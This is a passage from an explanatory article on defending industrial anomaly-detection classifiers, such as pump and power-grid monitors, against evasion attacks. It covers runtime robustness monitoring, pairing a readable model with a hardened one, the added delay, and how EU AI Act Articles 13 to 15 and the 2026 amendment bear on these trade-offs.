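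Gupta and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using some images they had altered. Robustly trained classifiers produced fewer conflicts than ordinary ones but still a considerable number, so the researchers recommend adding runtime monitoring to robust training. They tested robustness only on images, but they measured speed on 10.5 million records with 12 or 24 features, which is closer to the size of an industrial monitor's data. They expect the search to take longer as the history grows.

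A conflict does not show which of the two answers is wrong, and two genuine events on opposite sides of the decision boundary will also trigger a warning. If an intruder replays readings from a healthy pump, no conflict arises, because similar past readings were also labelled normal. For a linear monitor, the engineer can catch every conflict Clemont would find by flagging any decision whose absolute score is at most ε‖w‖*, the most the attacker could have shifted it. For the pump monitor with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, that means flagging every score between −1.05 and 1.05. Because this check is simpler, Clemont is more useful for opaque models than for short linear ones.

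All these measures can change which classifier is best. Suppose an intruder tampers with 10 of every 100 events and the outside checks catch 8 of those 10. Then 2 of the remaining 92 events (2.2%) are attacked, and monitor A becomes the better choice even without the operators' help. The engineer also has to recalculate the miss rates, because the attacks that pass the checks will tend to be smaller, or more consistent across sensors, than those the checks caught.

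### A readable model with a hardened second opinion

A utility can run A and B together and sound the alarm if either model does. An event then goes unnoticed only if both models miss it, so the pair misses at most 4% of ordinary events and at most 20% of attacked ones. These limits hold however closely the two models' mistakes are related, provided that 20% is B's true worst case. If the mistakes were independent, the rates would be 0.24% and 12%, but models trained on the same records usually share some mistakes. The pair also raises more false alarms, up to 80 a year if A alone raises 20 and B alone raises 60.

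Sounding an alarm only when both models detect an event would reduce false alarms, but the attacker would need to fool only one of them. The pair would then miss at least 60% of attacked events.

The operator needs a rule for disagreements before they happen. For a system where a missed event is worse than an unnecessary check, it could look like this:

| A (readable) | B (hardened) | What the operator does |
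|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | Follows the usual alarm procedure |
| Alarm | Normal | Treats it as an alarm and checks the sensor that contributed most to A's score |
| Normal | Alarm | Treats it as an alarm and checks the sensors that kept A's score low |
| Normal | Normal | Takes no action, apart from random audits |

Readability is useful here even though A is easier to fool. If B raises the alarm but A does not because vibration appears normal, A's contributions show that operators should check the vibration probe. As with reserve models, the second model is more useful if it relies on different sensors. But an intruder who can produce disagreements at will can keep operators busy with checks. The utility should therefore limit how long each check takes and look for a common cause when disagreements become frequent.

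Each added measure takes time.

| Measure | Source of the delay |
|---|---|
| Plausibility check on current readings | A short calculation |
| Middle value of three sensors | Waiting for the slowest sensor |
| Runtime robustness monitor | A search that took Gupta and colleagues between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision |
| Hardened second model | Little if both models run at once, but a person may need minutes to settle a disagreement |

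A search of several seconds would take longer than the power-grid classifier, which takes 1.1 seconds. A control room can often sound the alarm immediately, then confirm or withdraw it when the slower checks finish. That is reasonable if the first response is easy to reverse, such as calling an engineer. If the response is to disconnect customers, the utility has to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from acting on a false reading.

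### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the AI Act limits how far a supplier can trade readability, accuracy and robustness against one another in high-risk systems, which include some systems used in critical infrastructure and medical devices. Three of its articles directly affect this trade-off, and a high-risk system must satisfy all three.

Article 13, on transparency, requires that the people using a system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, according to the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*. A supplier could try to meet this duty with an opaque model, clear instructions and post-hoc explanations, so it does not require an interpretable classifier. The supplier owes the duty to the organisation that uses the system, so this wording does not oblige a utility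 to disclose a monitor's weights to the public.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, the supplier must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after the supplier has applied the Act's other requirements, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A supplier would therefore find it hard to argue that alert operators make protection against attacks unnecessary.

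That protection falls under *Article 15*, which, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors and faults, which a supplier may achieve through redundancy and backup plans. It treats evasion attacks as a cybersecurity matter and requires suppliers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them, so both detecting false readings and hardening the model can count towards compliance. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in its provisions.

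These requirements do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. *National Law Review* lists critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses and medical devices among the regulated products. A high-risk monitor for a power grid would therefore have to comply about eight months before one built into a medical device.

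The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act unchanged but narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A pump monitor that warns of a dangerous failure would probably qualify, but one that only helps to schedule maintenance might not. The amending law also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that act. The supplier must still meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy, resilience to faults, transparency and human oversight.
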